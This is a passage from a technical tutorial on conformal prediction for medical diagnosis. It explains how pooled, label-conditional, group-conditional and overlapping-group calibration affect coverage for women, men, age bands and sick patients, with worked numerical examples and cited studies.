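Setting a separate threshold for each label makes the prediction sets larger. Covering 90% of sick patients instead of 50% means including "disease" in the sets of patients with much weaker evidence of it, many of whom are healthy. In Vovk's spam experiment, where the classifier was very accurate, separate thresholds raised the share of two-label sets only from 0.86% to 1.68%. On the harder problems that Singh and colleagues studied, calibration by label brought average coverage of the rare label to 92.2%, but the share of cases with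 both labels or neither, which their system would pass to a human, rose from 12.5% to 38.3%. A clinic also needs enough sick patients to calibrate on. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that the sets become very large when a label has few calibration cases.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe an alternative that keeps all calibration patients together but weights them differently. To calibrate for women in the example, each sick patient would get a weight of $0.02/0.11 \approx 0.18$ and each healthy patient a weight of $0.98/0.89 \approx 1.10$, so that the weighted calibration set has the same prevalence as the women. This requires knowing the prevalence among women or estimating it from undiagnosed patients, and with an estimate the guarantee holds only approximately. The guarantee is also for 90% coverage of women as a whole, not of sick women. Pooled calibration already covered 94.1% of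 women, so reweighting would lower their threshold. This would bring overall coverage of women closer to 90%, but coverage of sick women would fall below 50%.

### When the classifier knows the patient's sex

The condition on the scores usually fails if sex is one of the classifier's inputs, even when the disease looks exactly the same in women and men. A likelihood ratio measures how much more often a finding occurs among the sick than among the healthy. Suppose a test result has a likelihood ratio of 10 in both sexes. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of disease before the test by this ratio:

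$$\text{Women: } \frac{2}{98} \times 10 = \frac{20}{98}, \quad\text{a probability of } \frac{20}{118} \approx 17\%$$

$$\text{Men: } \frac{20}{80} \times 10 = \frac{200}{80}, \quad\text{a probability of } \frac{200}{280} \approx 71\%$$

Both probabilities are correct, but a sick woman with this result has a score of 0.83 and a sick man with the same result has a score of 0.29. If the threshold admits "disease" at a probability of 30% or more, only the man's set includes it. A woman needs findings with a combined likelihood ratio of 21 to reach 30%, while a man needs 1.7. The problem is reversed for healthy patients, because the classifier gives a healthy man with a suspicious result a much lower probability of being healthy than a healthy woman with the same result.

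A simple model shows how much this matters. It keeps the prevalences of 2% and 20% and assumes equal numbers of women and men. In both sexes, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio is normally distributed with standard deviation 2 and a mean of 2 for the sick and −2 for the healthy. One classifier uses only these findings and the overall prevalence of 11%, while another also uses the patient's sex. With a very large calibration set and a 90% target, the coverage rates are as follows.

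| Classifier | Calibration | Sick women | Sick men | Healthy women | Healthy men | All women | All men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without sex | pooled | 38.4% | 38.4% | 96.4% | 96.4% | 95.2% | 84.8% |
| Without sex | by label | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| With sex | pooled | 9.6% | 47.9% | 99.5% | 90.9% | 97.7% | 82.3% |
| With sex | by label | 59.1% | 93.1% | 98.2% | 80.0% | 97.4% | 82.6% |

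For the classifier that doesn't use sex, calibration by label removes the gap between women and men. For the one that does, it greatly improves coverage of sick patients but leaves the gap almost unchanged, at about 15 points. Coverage among sick patients meets the 90% target, but ten in eleven of them are men, so the average mostly reflects their 93.1% coverage rather than the 59.1% for sick women. Calibrating by sex and label together would cover all four groups at 90%, provided there are enough sick women to calibrate on.

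Leaving sex out of the classifier solves less than the table suggests, because it discards correct information about risk and other features can stand in for sex. Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested this with an ordinary cut-off on predicted risk rather than with prediction sets. One cut-off for everyone detected 75.4% of past heart attacks in women and 89.0% in men. The gap averaged 12.8 points over five runs. Deleting every term involving sex from the fitted model reduced it to 4.3 points but produced more false alarms. They attribute most of the disparity to indirect effects of sex, since it had entered the model in combination with age, general health and smoking.

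### When the disease looks different in one group

Scores can also differ for a medical reason. If sick women have less typical symptoms than sick men, or symptoms that the classifier's features record poorly, their scores will be higher even when the classifier has no information about sex. The threshold for "disease" then mainly reflects men's scores, because most of the sick calibration patients are men.

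Among 1,000 women and 1,000 men with the same prevalences as before, 20 women and 200 men are sick. Calibration by label could cover 14 of the sick women (70%) and 184 of the sick men (92%), which is 90% of all sick patients. If coverage is 90% for healthy patients of both sexes, overall coverage is 89.6% for women and 90.4% for men. Almost nobody would investigate a gap that small, yet the prediction sets leave out "disease" for 30% of sick women and only 8% of sick men. The rarer the disease is in a group, the less the coverage of its sick members affects the group's overall coverage.

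The same problem can arise among healthy people of different ages. Healthy 85-year-olds generally do worse on memory tests than healthy 65-year-olds, so a dementia classifier may give the older group a lower probability of being healthy. A threshold for "healthy" calibrated mostly on younger patients would then leave that label out of the prediction set too often for the oldest patients.

More data on patients without a diagnosis cannot fix unequal coverage in general. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that no rule can find the right threshold for every label without new diagnoses when the populations may differ in arbitrary ways. If only the prevalence differs (label shift), a hospital can estimate the new prevalence from undiagnosed patients and adjust for it. But if sick women differ from sick men in an unknown way,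 the hospital needs data from women with confirmed diagnoses.

### When the records miss more disease in one group

This section has so far assumed that the recorded diagnoses are correct. But a disease can look rarer in women only because doctors miss it more often in them. Bellotti and Zhao note that when a system finds more disease in men, the cause may be a real difference in susceptibility or poor diagnosis in women, and that someone has to judge which it is. The two causes call for different responses, and coverage figures based on the same records can't be used to distinguish them.

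Conformal prediction guarantees coverage of whatever label the records contain. If they list a sick woman as healthy, a set containing only "healthy" counts as correct for her and a set containing only "disease" counts as an error. Sets with both labels or neither count the same way whichever diagnosis is true. Let $u$ be the share of a group who are sick but recorded as healthy. If the records are otherwise right, then

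$$\text{measured coverage} - \text{true coverage} = u \times (h - d),$$

where $h$ is the share of these patients whose set contains only "healthy" and $d$ the share whose set contains only "disease".

Measured coverage can be too low or too high. It is too low when the classifier detects the disease despite the faulty records, which makes $d$ larger than $h$. It is probably more often too high, because a classifier trained on such records learns to associate these findings in women with the label "healthy".

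Suppose that 10% of women and 10% of men have a disease, and that doctors diagnose all the men but only half of the women. Recorded prevalence is then 5% in women and 10% in men. Suppose also that 80% of the undiagnosed women get a prediction set containing only "healthy", 10% get only "disease" and 10% get both. Because these women are recorded as healthy, measured coverage wrongly counts the first group as covered and the second as missed. It is therefore $5\% \times (0.8 - 0.1) = 3.5$ percentage points too high for women, so a reported coverage of 90% corresponds to a true coverage of 86.5%.

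Coverage falls much more among the sick. If 100 of 1,000 women have the disease but only 50 have a recorded diagnosis, calibration by label might cover 45 of the diagnosed women, or 90%. If only 10 of the 50 undiagnosed women have "disease" in their prediction set, true coverage among sick women is 55%. Adding more patients from the same records or calibrating women separately would make the 90% estimate more precise but no closer to the true 55%.

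Bin Tareaf and colleagues acknowledge that their heart attack study has this limitation. Its labels come from a survey that asked people whether a health professional had ever told them they had had a heart attack, so undiagnosed attacks are not counted and people who died of one are not included. The model caught 75.4% of the diagnosed heart attacks in women. The osteoporosis figures come from a survey that scanned people's bones, so they do not depend on whether a doctor had noticed the disease. A hospital that suspects underdiagnosis could test a random sample of women and men, regardless of their records, and measure coverage against the results.

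## Calibrating each group separately

If one threshold covers women and men unequally, a hospital can compute one threshold from the women in its calibration set and another from the men. This method is usually called Mondrian conformal prediction, after the painter Piet Mondrian, as the review *Conformal Prediction* (2020) notes. His best-known paintings divide the canvas into rectangles, much as the method divides patients into categories.

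### Ranking women only among women

As before, a category can depend on the object, the label or both. Write $\kappa(x, y)$ for the one category to which object $x$ and label $y$ belong. For a new patient with object $x$ and a candidate label $y$ with score $s_y$, the p-value counts only calibration patients in the same category:

$$p_y = \frac{1 + \#\{\, i : \kappa(X_i, Y_i) = \kappa(x, y),\; S_i \ge s_y \,\}}{1 + \#\{\, i : \kappa(X_i, Y_i) = \kappa(x, y) \,\}} .$$

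The rule is still to keep a label $y$ if $p_y > \alpha$. For a group $G$ with $n_G$ calibration patients, this amounts to sorting the group's own scores and using the one in position $\lceil (n_G+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold.

Nine of the 19 calibration scores in the first example could belong to women (0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.09, 0.11, 0.15, 0.21 and 0.30) and the other ten to men. At a 10% error level, the women's threshold is then their 9th smallest score, 0.30, and the men's is their 10th, 0.81. The pooled threshold was 0.62. If the classifier gives a new patient 45% for "disease" and 55% for "healthy", the labels' scores are 0.55 and 0.45. With the pooled threshold, the prediction set contains both labels. With separate thresholds, the set still contains both labels for a man but is empty for a woman.

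Vovk proves that, for every category $g$ that has positive probability,

$$P\big(Y \in C(X) \mid \kappa(X, Y) = g\big) \ge 1-\alpha .$$

The proof applies the ranking argument within the category. Suppose the calibration set has 1,000 patients, 400 of them women, and the new patient is a woman. Exchangeability means that all orders of the 1,001 patients are equally likely. This includes the orders that keep every man in place and only rearrange the women, so the new woman's score is equally likely to take any rank among the 401 women's scores. The threshold is the 361st smallest of the 400 women's calibration scores, which gives a coverage of 361/401, or just over 90%. The same argument works for any number of women, so the guarantee also holds on average over all the numbers that could have occurred. Angelopoulos and colleagues give this as a lemma, which implies the guarantees for groups,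 labels and combinations of the two.

The argument relies only on swapping patients within a category, so the mix of categories in the calibration set does not matter. A hospital with few women on record can recruit more women without recruiting more men, as long as the new women are like those it will see later.

### How many patients a group needs

Each group now needs at least 19 calibration patients to rule out any label at an error level of 5%, or nine at 10%, however large the whole calibration set is. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and everyone in the group gets both labels. With exactly 19 or nine, the threshold is the group's highest score, so one unusual patient determines the prediction sets of everyone in the group.

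When a group is too small for a finite threshold, some software uses the group's highest calibration score instead, which breaks the guarantee. A new patient's score is then at or below the threshold with probability $n_G/(n_G+1)$, so a group with five calibration patients has an average coverage of 83%, whatever the target. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, made this choice when they forecast biomarkers of Alzheimer's disease, because an infinite range is of no use to a clinician. Coverage in their 1,346 small groups followed the formula closely. Among people with two copies of the risk gene APOE4, it was 58% against a target of 95%, about what the formula gives for one or two calibration patients. Buyers of a system with separate thresholds therefore need to know how it handles groups that are too small.

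Even above the minimum, a group's actual coverage depends on luck. For scores without ties, the coverage that a group gets from one particular calibration follows the Beta distribution given earlier, with the group's size in place of $n$. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) derives this from the fact that coverage depends only on ranks, which is why the classifier's quality does not enter. At a 10% error level the distribution has these properties:

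| Calibration patients in the group | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90.0% | 9.0 points | 23% |
| 19 | 90.0% | 6.5 points | 20% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 11% |
| 100 | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 5.5% |
| 500 | 90.0% | 1.3 points | under 0.1% |

*Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026), which groups cases by the kinds of data available, recommends about 100 calibration cases per group for a stable threshold. That seems reasonable for a single group but less reasonable when there are many groups.

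A hospital with 800 calibration patients might want a separate threshold for each combination of two sexes and four age bands. If the eight cells are equally large, each has 100 patients. With a single threshold set from all 800 patients, the standard deviation of coverage is 1.1 percentage points. With separate thresholds, it is 3.0 points in each cell, and there is about a 36% chance that at least one cell has coverage below 85%. If the classifier works equally well in all eight cells, so that their scores have the same distribution, a pooled threshold would give them all the same coverage. Separate thresholds would put the best-covered and worst-covered cells about 8 points apart on average, by chance alone. This is as large as the gap between women and men that pooled calibration produced in the earlier example with prevalences of 2% and 20%.

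Separate calibration removes a systematic gap in coverage but adds a random one, so it helps only if the systematic gap is larger. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* describes a case in which it did not help. The task was to predict Americans' answers, on a five-point scale, to a question about the expected impact of AI. The twelve groups, defined by race and education, had between 32 and 355 calibration cases each. With a single threshold for all groups, coverage in the best-covered and worst-covered groups differed by 13.5 percentage points, averaged over 100 random splits of the data. Separate thresholds widened this gap to 14.7 points and made the prediction sets slightly larger.

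However, these figures exaggerate the unfairness of both methods. The test groups were about as small as the calibration groups, so much of the gap in any one split was probably measurement noise. Averaged over all 100 splits, the groups' coverage under the pooled threshold ranged only from 86.7% to 92.3%. Separate calibration raised coverage for the worst-covered group, Black college graduates, to 92.5%, but its prediction sets grew by 0.44 labels on average.

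A compromise is to move each group's threshold part of the way towards the pooled one. The survey study gives the group's own threshold a weight of $n_G/(n_G+50)$, which is 0.47 for a group of 45 and 0.88 for a group of 355. This brought the gap back to 13.3 points, but the method has no proof of coverage. Zhong and colleagues instead enlarged each group's calibration set. They split their data into ten parts and scored each person with a model that had not trained on that person, so nearly everyone could be used for calibration. The typical group grew from about 17 cases to about 78. Because the scores come from different models, the proven coverage is weaker, roughly $1-2\alpha$, or 80% for a target of 90%. Large surveys do not need these methods. Bin Tareaf and colleagues, who had more than 440,000 respondents, restored the target coverage in every group by sex and age just by calibrating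 each group separately.

### The average over calibrations that never happen

In the table above, average coverage is at least 90% in every row, including the one with nine patients. The usual guarantee applies only to this average. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) describes it as controlling only the mean of the Beta distribution, while the lower tail shows how often a calibration gives low coverage.

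Kladny and colleagues object that this average would suit a hospital that collected a new calibration set before each round of predictions, which hospitals do not do. Separate calibration strengthens this objection because it replaces one large calibration set with several small ones.

The answer is to make a different promise, about the one calibration that does happen. One chooses a probability $\delta$, such as 5%, and requires that coverage reach 90% in all but that share of calibrations. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to do this by running the ordinary method at a stricter error level. In terms of positions, the threshold is the smallest $k$-th score for which

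$$P\big(\text{Beta}(k,\; n_G+1-k) < 1-\alpha\big) \le \delta .$$

With 100 patients in a group, this makes the threshold the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st. Average coverage rises to 95%, and the prediction sets get larger. With 500 patients, the threshold moves only from the 451st smallest score to the 462nd, and average coverage is 92%. The group must also have at least 29 patients, compared with nine for the usual guarantee, because the highest of $n_G$ scores gives less than 90% coverage with probability $0.9^{n_G}$, which first falls below 5% at 29 patients. The stricter guarantee also requires independent draws from one population, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

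In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) propose the same kind of guarantee for an engineering problem. They want to know a model's error in each region of an aircraft, but some regions have little data because the simulations are computationally demanding. They agree that the averaged guarantee is less relevant in those regions, and propose replacing it with a probabilistic statement about a single calibrated predictor.

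The two sides agree on the mathematics. Kladny and colleagues consider the known bounds for a single calibration informative only for very large calibration sets, which is a fair description of the ordinary threshold. With 100 patients, one can be 95% confident only that its coverage is at least about 85%. A stricter threshold can give small groups a meaningful guarantee, replacing the hidden risk of low coverage with larger prediction sets. The more groups there are, the larger the sets must be. For all eight groups of 100 patients to reach 90% coverage simultaneously, with 95% confidence, each group's threshold must be its 98th smallest score, which means an average coverage of 97%. If the 800 patients were a single group, an average coverage of 92% would be enough.

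### Why correct coverage for women can hurt sick women

Suppose now that there are plenty of patients and luck plays no part. Separate calibration can still do harm. In the earlier example, 2% of women and 20% of men had the disease, and a pooled threshold covered 95% of the healthy and 50% of the sick. Women's coverage was 94.1%, which is above the target. Separate calibration lowers their threshold until coverage is about 90%. One way of getting there is

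$$0.98 \times 91.5\% + 0.02 \times 25\% = 90.2\% .$$

Group coverage is now on target, but only five of the 20 sick women in every 1,000 have a set that contains "disease", down from ten.

The figures of 91.5% and 25% are not a contrived worst case. The simple model from the previous section gives nearly the same result:

| Classifier | Calibration | Sick women | Sick men | Healthy women | Healthy men |
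|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without sex | pooled | 38.4% | 38.4% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Without sex | by sex | 23.3% | 55.2% | 91.4% | 98.7% |
| With sex | pooled | 9.6% | 47.9% | 99.5% | 90.9% |
| With sex | by sex | 0.6% | 65.2% | 91.8% | 96.2% |

In all four rows overall coverage is 90%, and in the rows calibrated by sex it is 90% for women and for men. Calibrating by sex raises coverage for sick men but lowers it for sick women. If the classifier uses the patient's sex as an input, almost no sick woman has "disease" in her set. Most women are healthy and easy to recognise as healthy, so a very strict threshold is enough to cover 90% of women. In the last row, a label enters a woman's set only if the classifier gives it a probability of at least 96%. The disease is so rare among women that few sick women have findings strong enough for "disease" to reach that probability.

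A simple safeguard, used by Zhong and colleagues, is to take the larger of the group's own threshold and the pooled one. A higher threshold can only add labels, so each group keeps its guarantee (if its own threshold is valid) and no patient's set loses a label that pooled calibration would have included. In the example, men's coverage would rise to 90% and women's would stay at 94.1%. Half of sick women would still have a set without "disease", as with pooled calibration.

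### Calibrating by sex and diagnosis together

To guarantee coverage for sick women, the method must calibrate them as a separate group. Calibrating by sex and label together does this with four thresholds, one each for sick women, healthy women, sick men and healthy men. For a new female patient, the method compares her score for "disease" with the scores of sick women and her score for "healthy" with the scores of healthy women.

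The guarantee then holds in each of the four categories. Women, men, the sick and the healthy are therefore each covered at 90% or more, since each group's coverage is an average over two of these categories. The guarantee no longer depends on prevalence. In the model, the classifier also produces the same sets whether or not it knows the patient's sex. Knowing it shifts the log-odds of disease by the same amount for every woman, which leaves their order unchanged, and the thresholds adjust for the shift.

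The difficulty is finding enough sick women. At a prevalence of 2%, only one woman in 50 helps to set the threshold for "disease".

| Sick patients of one sex | What they allow | Women needed on average (2% sick) | Men needed on average (20% sick) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | ruling out "disease" at a 10% error level | 450 | 45 |
| 19 | ruling out "disease" at a 5% error level | 950 | 95 |
| 50 | coverage with a standard deviation of 4.1 points | 2,500 | 250 |
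| 100 | coverage with a standard deviation of 3.0 points | 5,000 | 500 |

These figures are averages, so a hospital that calibrates on 450 women has almost an even chance of finding fewer than nine with the disease. For a 95% chance of at least nine, it needs roughly 720 women. The hospital with 800 calibration patients has about 400 women, of whom about eight are sick, one fewer than it needs. Every woman's prediction set would therefore contain "disease", and the system could never rule it out. Splitting the women into four age bands would leave about two sick women in each.

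Hospitals can shorten the search, because the proof does not require the calibration set to reflect the true prevalence. They can add women with confirmed diagnoses from older records or other clinics without adding healthy women. The added women must resemble the sick women on whom the system will be used. Patients from a specialist ward often have more advanced disease, which is easier to recognise. Their scores would be too low, which would make the threshold too low and leave early cases uncovered.

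Adding more patients doesn't solve the other problem, which affects healthy women. At 90% coverage, the prediction sets omit the correct label for 10% of them, or 98 of the 980 healthy women in every 1,000. In the model, all 98 get a set that contains only "disease". About 136 of the 1,000 women get both labels. Vovk points out that different categories can have different error levels, and a rare disease is a good reason to use them. Lowering the error level for healthy women to 2%, while keeping it at 10% for sick women, reduces the 98 wrong single labels to about 20 but raises the number of women with both labels from 136 to about 220. Clinicians would have to judge whether avoiding those false alarms justifies the additional second examinations.

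### Choosing age bands

Sex usually comes with defined categories, but someone has to choose the age bands. Narrower bands describe patients better but leave fewer patients in each band for calibration. The scarcest category limits how narrow the bands can be. If a hospital wants 100 sick women in each of four bands and 2% of women in every band are sick, it needs 20,000 women. With two bands, it would need 10,000.

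Within that limit, the cutoffs between age bands matter most where the classifier's scores change fastest with age, because a band's coverage is an average over its members. Alzheimer's dementia is several times as common at 85 as at 65, so a single band for everyone over 65 would combine patients with very different scores. The disease is so rare under 50 that dividing that band further would gain little. Bands of equal width are therefore seldom the best choice. Using wide bands for the young and narrower ones for the old also spreads the sick patients more evenly across bands when a disease becomes more common with age.

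Dividing patients into age bands makes the threshold jump at each boundary. In the example with 19 patients, the thresholds were 0.30 for women and 0.81 for men. If two neighbouring age bands had these thresholds, a patient with probabilities of 45% and 55% would go from an empty set to both labels on the birthday that moved them from the lower threshold to the higher one, with no change in health. A large difference between neighbouring thresholds can be real or can be noise from small groups, and the Beta distribution helps to judge which is more likely.

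Developers must fix the age bands before they look at the calibration scores. The ranking argument works only if the new patient's score is equally likely to take any rank among the scores in her group. This is no longer true if developers used the calibration scores to choose the bands.

Suppose one scheme puts a 65-year-old woman in an age band from 61 to 65, and another puts her in a band from 65 to 69. Each band has 50 calibration patients, few of whom are in both, and scores have the same distribution at all these ages. If the developer fixes either scheme in advance, her coverage is about 90%. If the developer instead computes both thresholds and chooses the scheme with the lower one to get smaller prediction sets, her coverage falls to about 88%. Trying more schemes, or moving a boundary so that a few high scores fall outside her band, would lower it further. The developer could not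 detect this from the calibration data, because every band would still appear to have the right threshold.

Developers can safely use the training data to choose age bands. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow groups to be chosen using the data that the classifier was trained on, and Vovk's categories may depend on those data too. However, developers should not use the classifier's scores for its own training patients, because these are too low and may hide the ages at which it performs poorly. Instead, they can train it repeatedly on part of the training data and score the patients left out each time. They can also split the calibration set in half, choose the bands on one half and compute the thresholds on the other, but this leaves half as many patients per band.

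The same rule applies to anyone who measures coverage afterwards. Before looking at any coverage figures, Zhong and colleagues named the group they expected to be at highest risk for each attribute, which for age was people aged 80 and over. Searching a long list of groups for the worst one will turn up low coverage somewhere, even in a perfectly calibrated system. Keeping a guarantee when groups are chosen from the data requires a method designed for it, such as the one in *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups* (2024).

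## Groups that overlap, are small or are not recorded

A 72-year-old woman with diabetes belongs to three groups: women, patients over 70 and patients with diabetes. Calibrating each group separately gives her three thresholds and no rule for choosing between them, because the method requires each patient to be in exactly one group. One solution is to split the groups until they no longer overlap, and calibrate women over 70 with diabetes separately.

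Suppose a hospital has 800 calibration patients, including 400 women, 160 patients over 70 and 80 with diabetes. If these features are unrelated, only about eight patients will be women over 70 with diabetes. A 90% threshold needs at least nine, so every such woman would get both labels. Ten yes-or-no features would produce 1,024 combinations. Deng, Ardeshir and Hsu (2023), in *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning*, point out that using a separate threshold for each combination also weakens the coverage guarantee for the original groups. The guarantee for women as a whole, for example, would rely on many thresholds, each set from few patients, instead of one set from all 400 women.

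A hospital that wants 90% coverage among women, among patients over 70 and among patients with diabetes does not need a threshold for every combination of these groups.

### Taking the largest threshold

Barber and colleagues calibrate each group separately and then give each patient the largest threshold among their groups. If the thresholds are 0.50 for women, 0.62 for patients over 70 and 0.55 for patients with diabetes, a 72-year-old woman with diabetes gets 0.62. Every woman's threshold is at least 0.50, and a higher threshold can only add labels, so coverage among women stays at or above 90%. The same reasoning applies to every listed group, and the guarantee is exact, meaning that it has no error term.

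Using the largest threshold among a patient's groups raises coverage above the target and therefore makes the sets larger. Part of the excess comes from chance, because the largest of several noisy thresholds is usually one that came out too high. If three groups of 100 calibration patients had the same distribution of scores and no patients in common, each threshold would cover about 90% on average, but the largest of the three would cover about 92.5%. Small groups make this worse. If a hospital adds a group with only eight calibration patients, everyone in that group gets both labels, whatever other groups they belong to. Barber and colleagues therefore guarantee coverage only for groups above a minimum share of the population, and leave out groups with too few calibration patients.

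### Adding up a threshold from group memberships

Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022), in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, fit one threshold that depends on all of a patient's groups together. It starts from a base value and adds an adjustment for each group she belongs to:

$$g(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_W\,\mathbf 1\{\text{woman}\} + \beta_A\,\mathbf 1\{\text{over 70}\} + \beta_D\,\mathbf 1\{\text{diabetes}\}.$$

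They choose the adjustments by quantile regression, which fits a percentile where ordinary regression fits an average. It minimises the total pinball loss over the calibration patients. For a patient with score $S$ and threshold $g$, the loss is

$$\ell(g, S) = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha)(S-g) & \text{if } S \ge g,\\ \alpha\,(g-S) & \text{if } S < g. \end{cases}$$

At a 10% error level, a slight increase in the women's adjustment lowers the loss by 0.9 times the increase for each woman whose score is above her threshold and raises it by 0.1 times the increase for each woman whose score is below. These changes cancel out at the best fit, when 10% of women are above their thresholds. The same reasoning applies to every other group on the list, such as patients over 70, because each group's adjustment affects only its own members. The best fit therefore leaves 10% of each group above their thresholds,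 even when the groups overlap.

For example, suppose the two groups are women and older patients, with equal numbers of younger men, younger women, older men and older women, and a very large calibration set. Scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, except among older women, for whom the classifier performs less well and scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8. A best fit has a base threshold of 0.32 and adds 0.16 for women and 0.16 for older patients, so the threshold for older women is 0.64. The table gives the coverage.

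| Method | Younger men | Younger women | Older men | Older women | All women | All older patients | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled threshold | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Largest threshold | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Sum of adjustments | 80% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Four separate thresholds | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

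Summing the adjustments brings coverage to 90% for women and for older patients, without the excess coverage that the largest threshold produces. But coverage for older women is 80%, because they were not listed as a separate group. Listing them would add a fourth term to the regression, which would then reproduce the four separate thresholds. When there are many features, the regression needs far fewer terms than there are separate thresholds. Ten yes-or-no features, for example, need 11 terms instead of 1,024 thresholds.

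Jung and colleagues fit the regression once, using only the calibration patients. The fit covers 90% of those patients by construction, but coverage tends to be lower for new patients, who were not used in the fit. For the same reason, using the 9th smallest of 10 calibration scores as the threshold gives less than 90% coverage on average. The method's group guarantee is therefore approximate. With high probability over the calibration set, coverage in every group is close to the target, provided the scores do not cluster too tightly around single values.

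Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, remove the error by including the new patient in the fit. For each candidate label, they add the patient to the calibration set with the score that label would give, refit the regression, and keep the label if its score is at or below the patient's fitted threshold. With the true label, the new patient is one of $n+1$ interchangeable patients. At most 10% of the women in the fit have scores above their thresholds, and a new woman is equally likely to be any of the women in the fit. Her coverage is therefore at least 90%, and the same holds for every other group on the list.

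Their guarantee is exact and also has an upper limit. If the scores have a continuous distribution and $\mathcal G$ is the list of groups, counting "everyone" as one of them, then

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(Y \in C(X) \mid X \in G) \;\le\; 1-\alpha + \frac{|\mathcal G|}{(n+1)\,P(X \in G)} .$$

The possible excess over 90% is roughly the number of terms divided by the number of calibration patients in the group. In the hospital with 800 calibration patients and four terms, coverage is between 90% and 91% for women, between 90% and 92.5% for patients over 70, and between 90% and 95% for patients with diabetes. If the hospital added a fifth term for women over 70 with diabetes, the upper limit for that group would be above 100%, because it has only eight calibration patients. Overlap no longer adds much to the possible excess, but a very small group size still does. A randomised version gives exactly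 90% in every group, though two patients with identical data can then get different sets.

In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, the one-off regression had coverage noticeably below the target when there was one term for every 10 or 20 calibration patients, while their method stayed close to the target. Their method has to refit for each new patient, but two possible diagnoses require only two regressions per patient, which is practical in a clinic.

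Gibbs and colleagues' guarantee is an average over calibrations, whereas Jung and colleagues' applies to the one calibration that a hospital has. Guarantees for a single calibration can be very weak. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) derives one for the one-off regression. With four terms and a million calibration patients, the first version of its bound still allows coverage to fall more than 25 percentage points short in a group that makes up a tenth of patients, though the paper later tightens the bound.

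The one-off regression works well in practice when there is plenty of data. Jung and colleagues simulated a prediction task with 20 overlapping groups and calibrated on 15,000 cases. Coverage was almost exactly 90% in every group, while the largest-threshold method covered too much in nearly all of them. They found the same pattern when they predicted Californians' incomes, with groups defined by race and by sex.

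In the table, coverage of women is 90% overall, but 100% for those with a threshold of 0.48 and 80% for those with a threshold of 0.64. The second algorithm corrects such differences. It searches for a combination of group and threshold value at which coverage misses the target, corrects the threshold for those patients, and repeats. In the example, it would bring coverage to 90% for all four kinds of patient. In the simulation, it needed about 46 rounds on average and brought coverage within one percentage point of the target in every group. The algorithm's coverage guarantee is also approximate, and it is weakest for rare combinations of group and threshold.

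All these groups are defined by features alone, so a method can meet its coverage guarantee for women overall and still leave "disease" out of most sick women's prediction sets. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the one-off regression to groups defined by features and label together. A hospital could then list sick women and sick patients over 70 as overlapping groups, again with an approximate guarantee.

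### Choosing among the groups' own predictors

Deng and colleagues instead start by calibrating a separate predictor for each group, with one for women, one for patients over 70 and one for patients with diabetes. They then use a second batch of patients with known diagnoses to run a multi-group learning algorithm, which combines these predictors into one. In every group, the combined predictor misses the true label almost as rarely as the best of the separate predictors does there. The predictor calibrated for women misses the true label for at most about 10% of women, so the combined predictor misses it for at most about 10% of them plus an error term.

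For the algorithm that they use, the error term in a group with $n_G$ patients in the second batch is of the order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal H|\,|\mathcal G|/\delta)}{n_G}} ,$$

where $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of predictors and $\delta$ the accepted chance of failure. The guarantee is approximate, but it requires no smoothness of the scores, and its error shrinks faster than in the analysis by Jung and colleagues. Halving the error takes about four times as many patients instead of about sixteen. The numbers are still large. With three groups, 400 women in the second batch and a 5% chance of failure, the expression is already about 11 percentage points, before a constant factor.

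When all the predictors use the same classifier and score, the one with the highest threshold misses least in every group, because its sets contain all the labels that the others include. Under the definition, the combined predictor must then cover nearly as much as that one in every group, even where a lower threshold would reach 90%. Deng and colleagues present their method as less conservative than taking the largest threshold, but counting only misses does not penalize large sets.

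### Letting the data pick the groups

*Approximation to object conditional validity with inductive conformal predictors* (Bellotti, 2021) presents an algorithm that finds regions of the feature space where coverage differs from the target. Unlike the methods above, it does not need the hospital to list its groups, though it can use such a list. The algorithm, called the iterative feedback-adjusted conformity measure (IFACM), measures the deviations in the training data, adjusts the score to make sets larger where coverage is too low and smaller where it is too high, and repeats. Bellotti aims to approximate the target coverage within groups and measures the result, but does not prove a guarantee.

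Bellotti and Zhao compared IFACM with pooled and separate calibration on ISIC2019, a public collection of skin images. They trained a standard image classifier and set target coverages of 80% and 90%. All three methods came close to the target overall. With pooled calibration, coverage was above the target in the majority subgroup and far below it in two minority subgroups. Separate calibration and IFACM brought coverage closer to the target in all three subgroups but produced larger prediction sets.

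However, the subgroups were defined by diagnosis as well as age and sex. The majority subgroup was women aged up to 40 with an ordinary mole, and the minority subgroups were women aged 41 to 55 and men over 70 with benign keratosis, a harmless growth. A clinic cannot assign a patient to such a subgroup before the diagnosis, so the experiment measures coverage for combinations of features and label, not group coverage. It also cannot separate the effect of age and sex from the effect of diagnosis. Pooled calibration usually covers rarer diagnoses less well, which alone could explain the poor results for both keratosis subgroups. Comparing patients of different ages who all had keratosis would have been more informative. In Bellotti and Zhao's second experiment, on incomes, the subgroups also depend on the income that the model is meant to predict.

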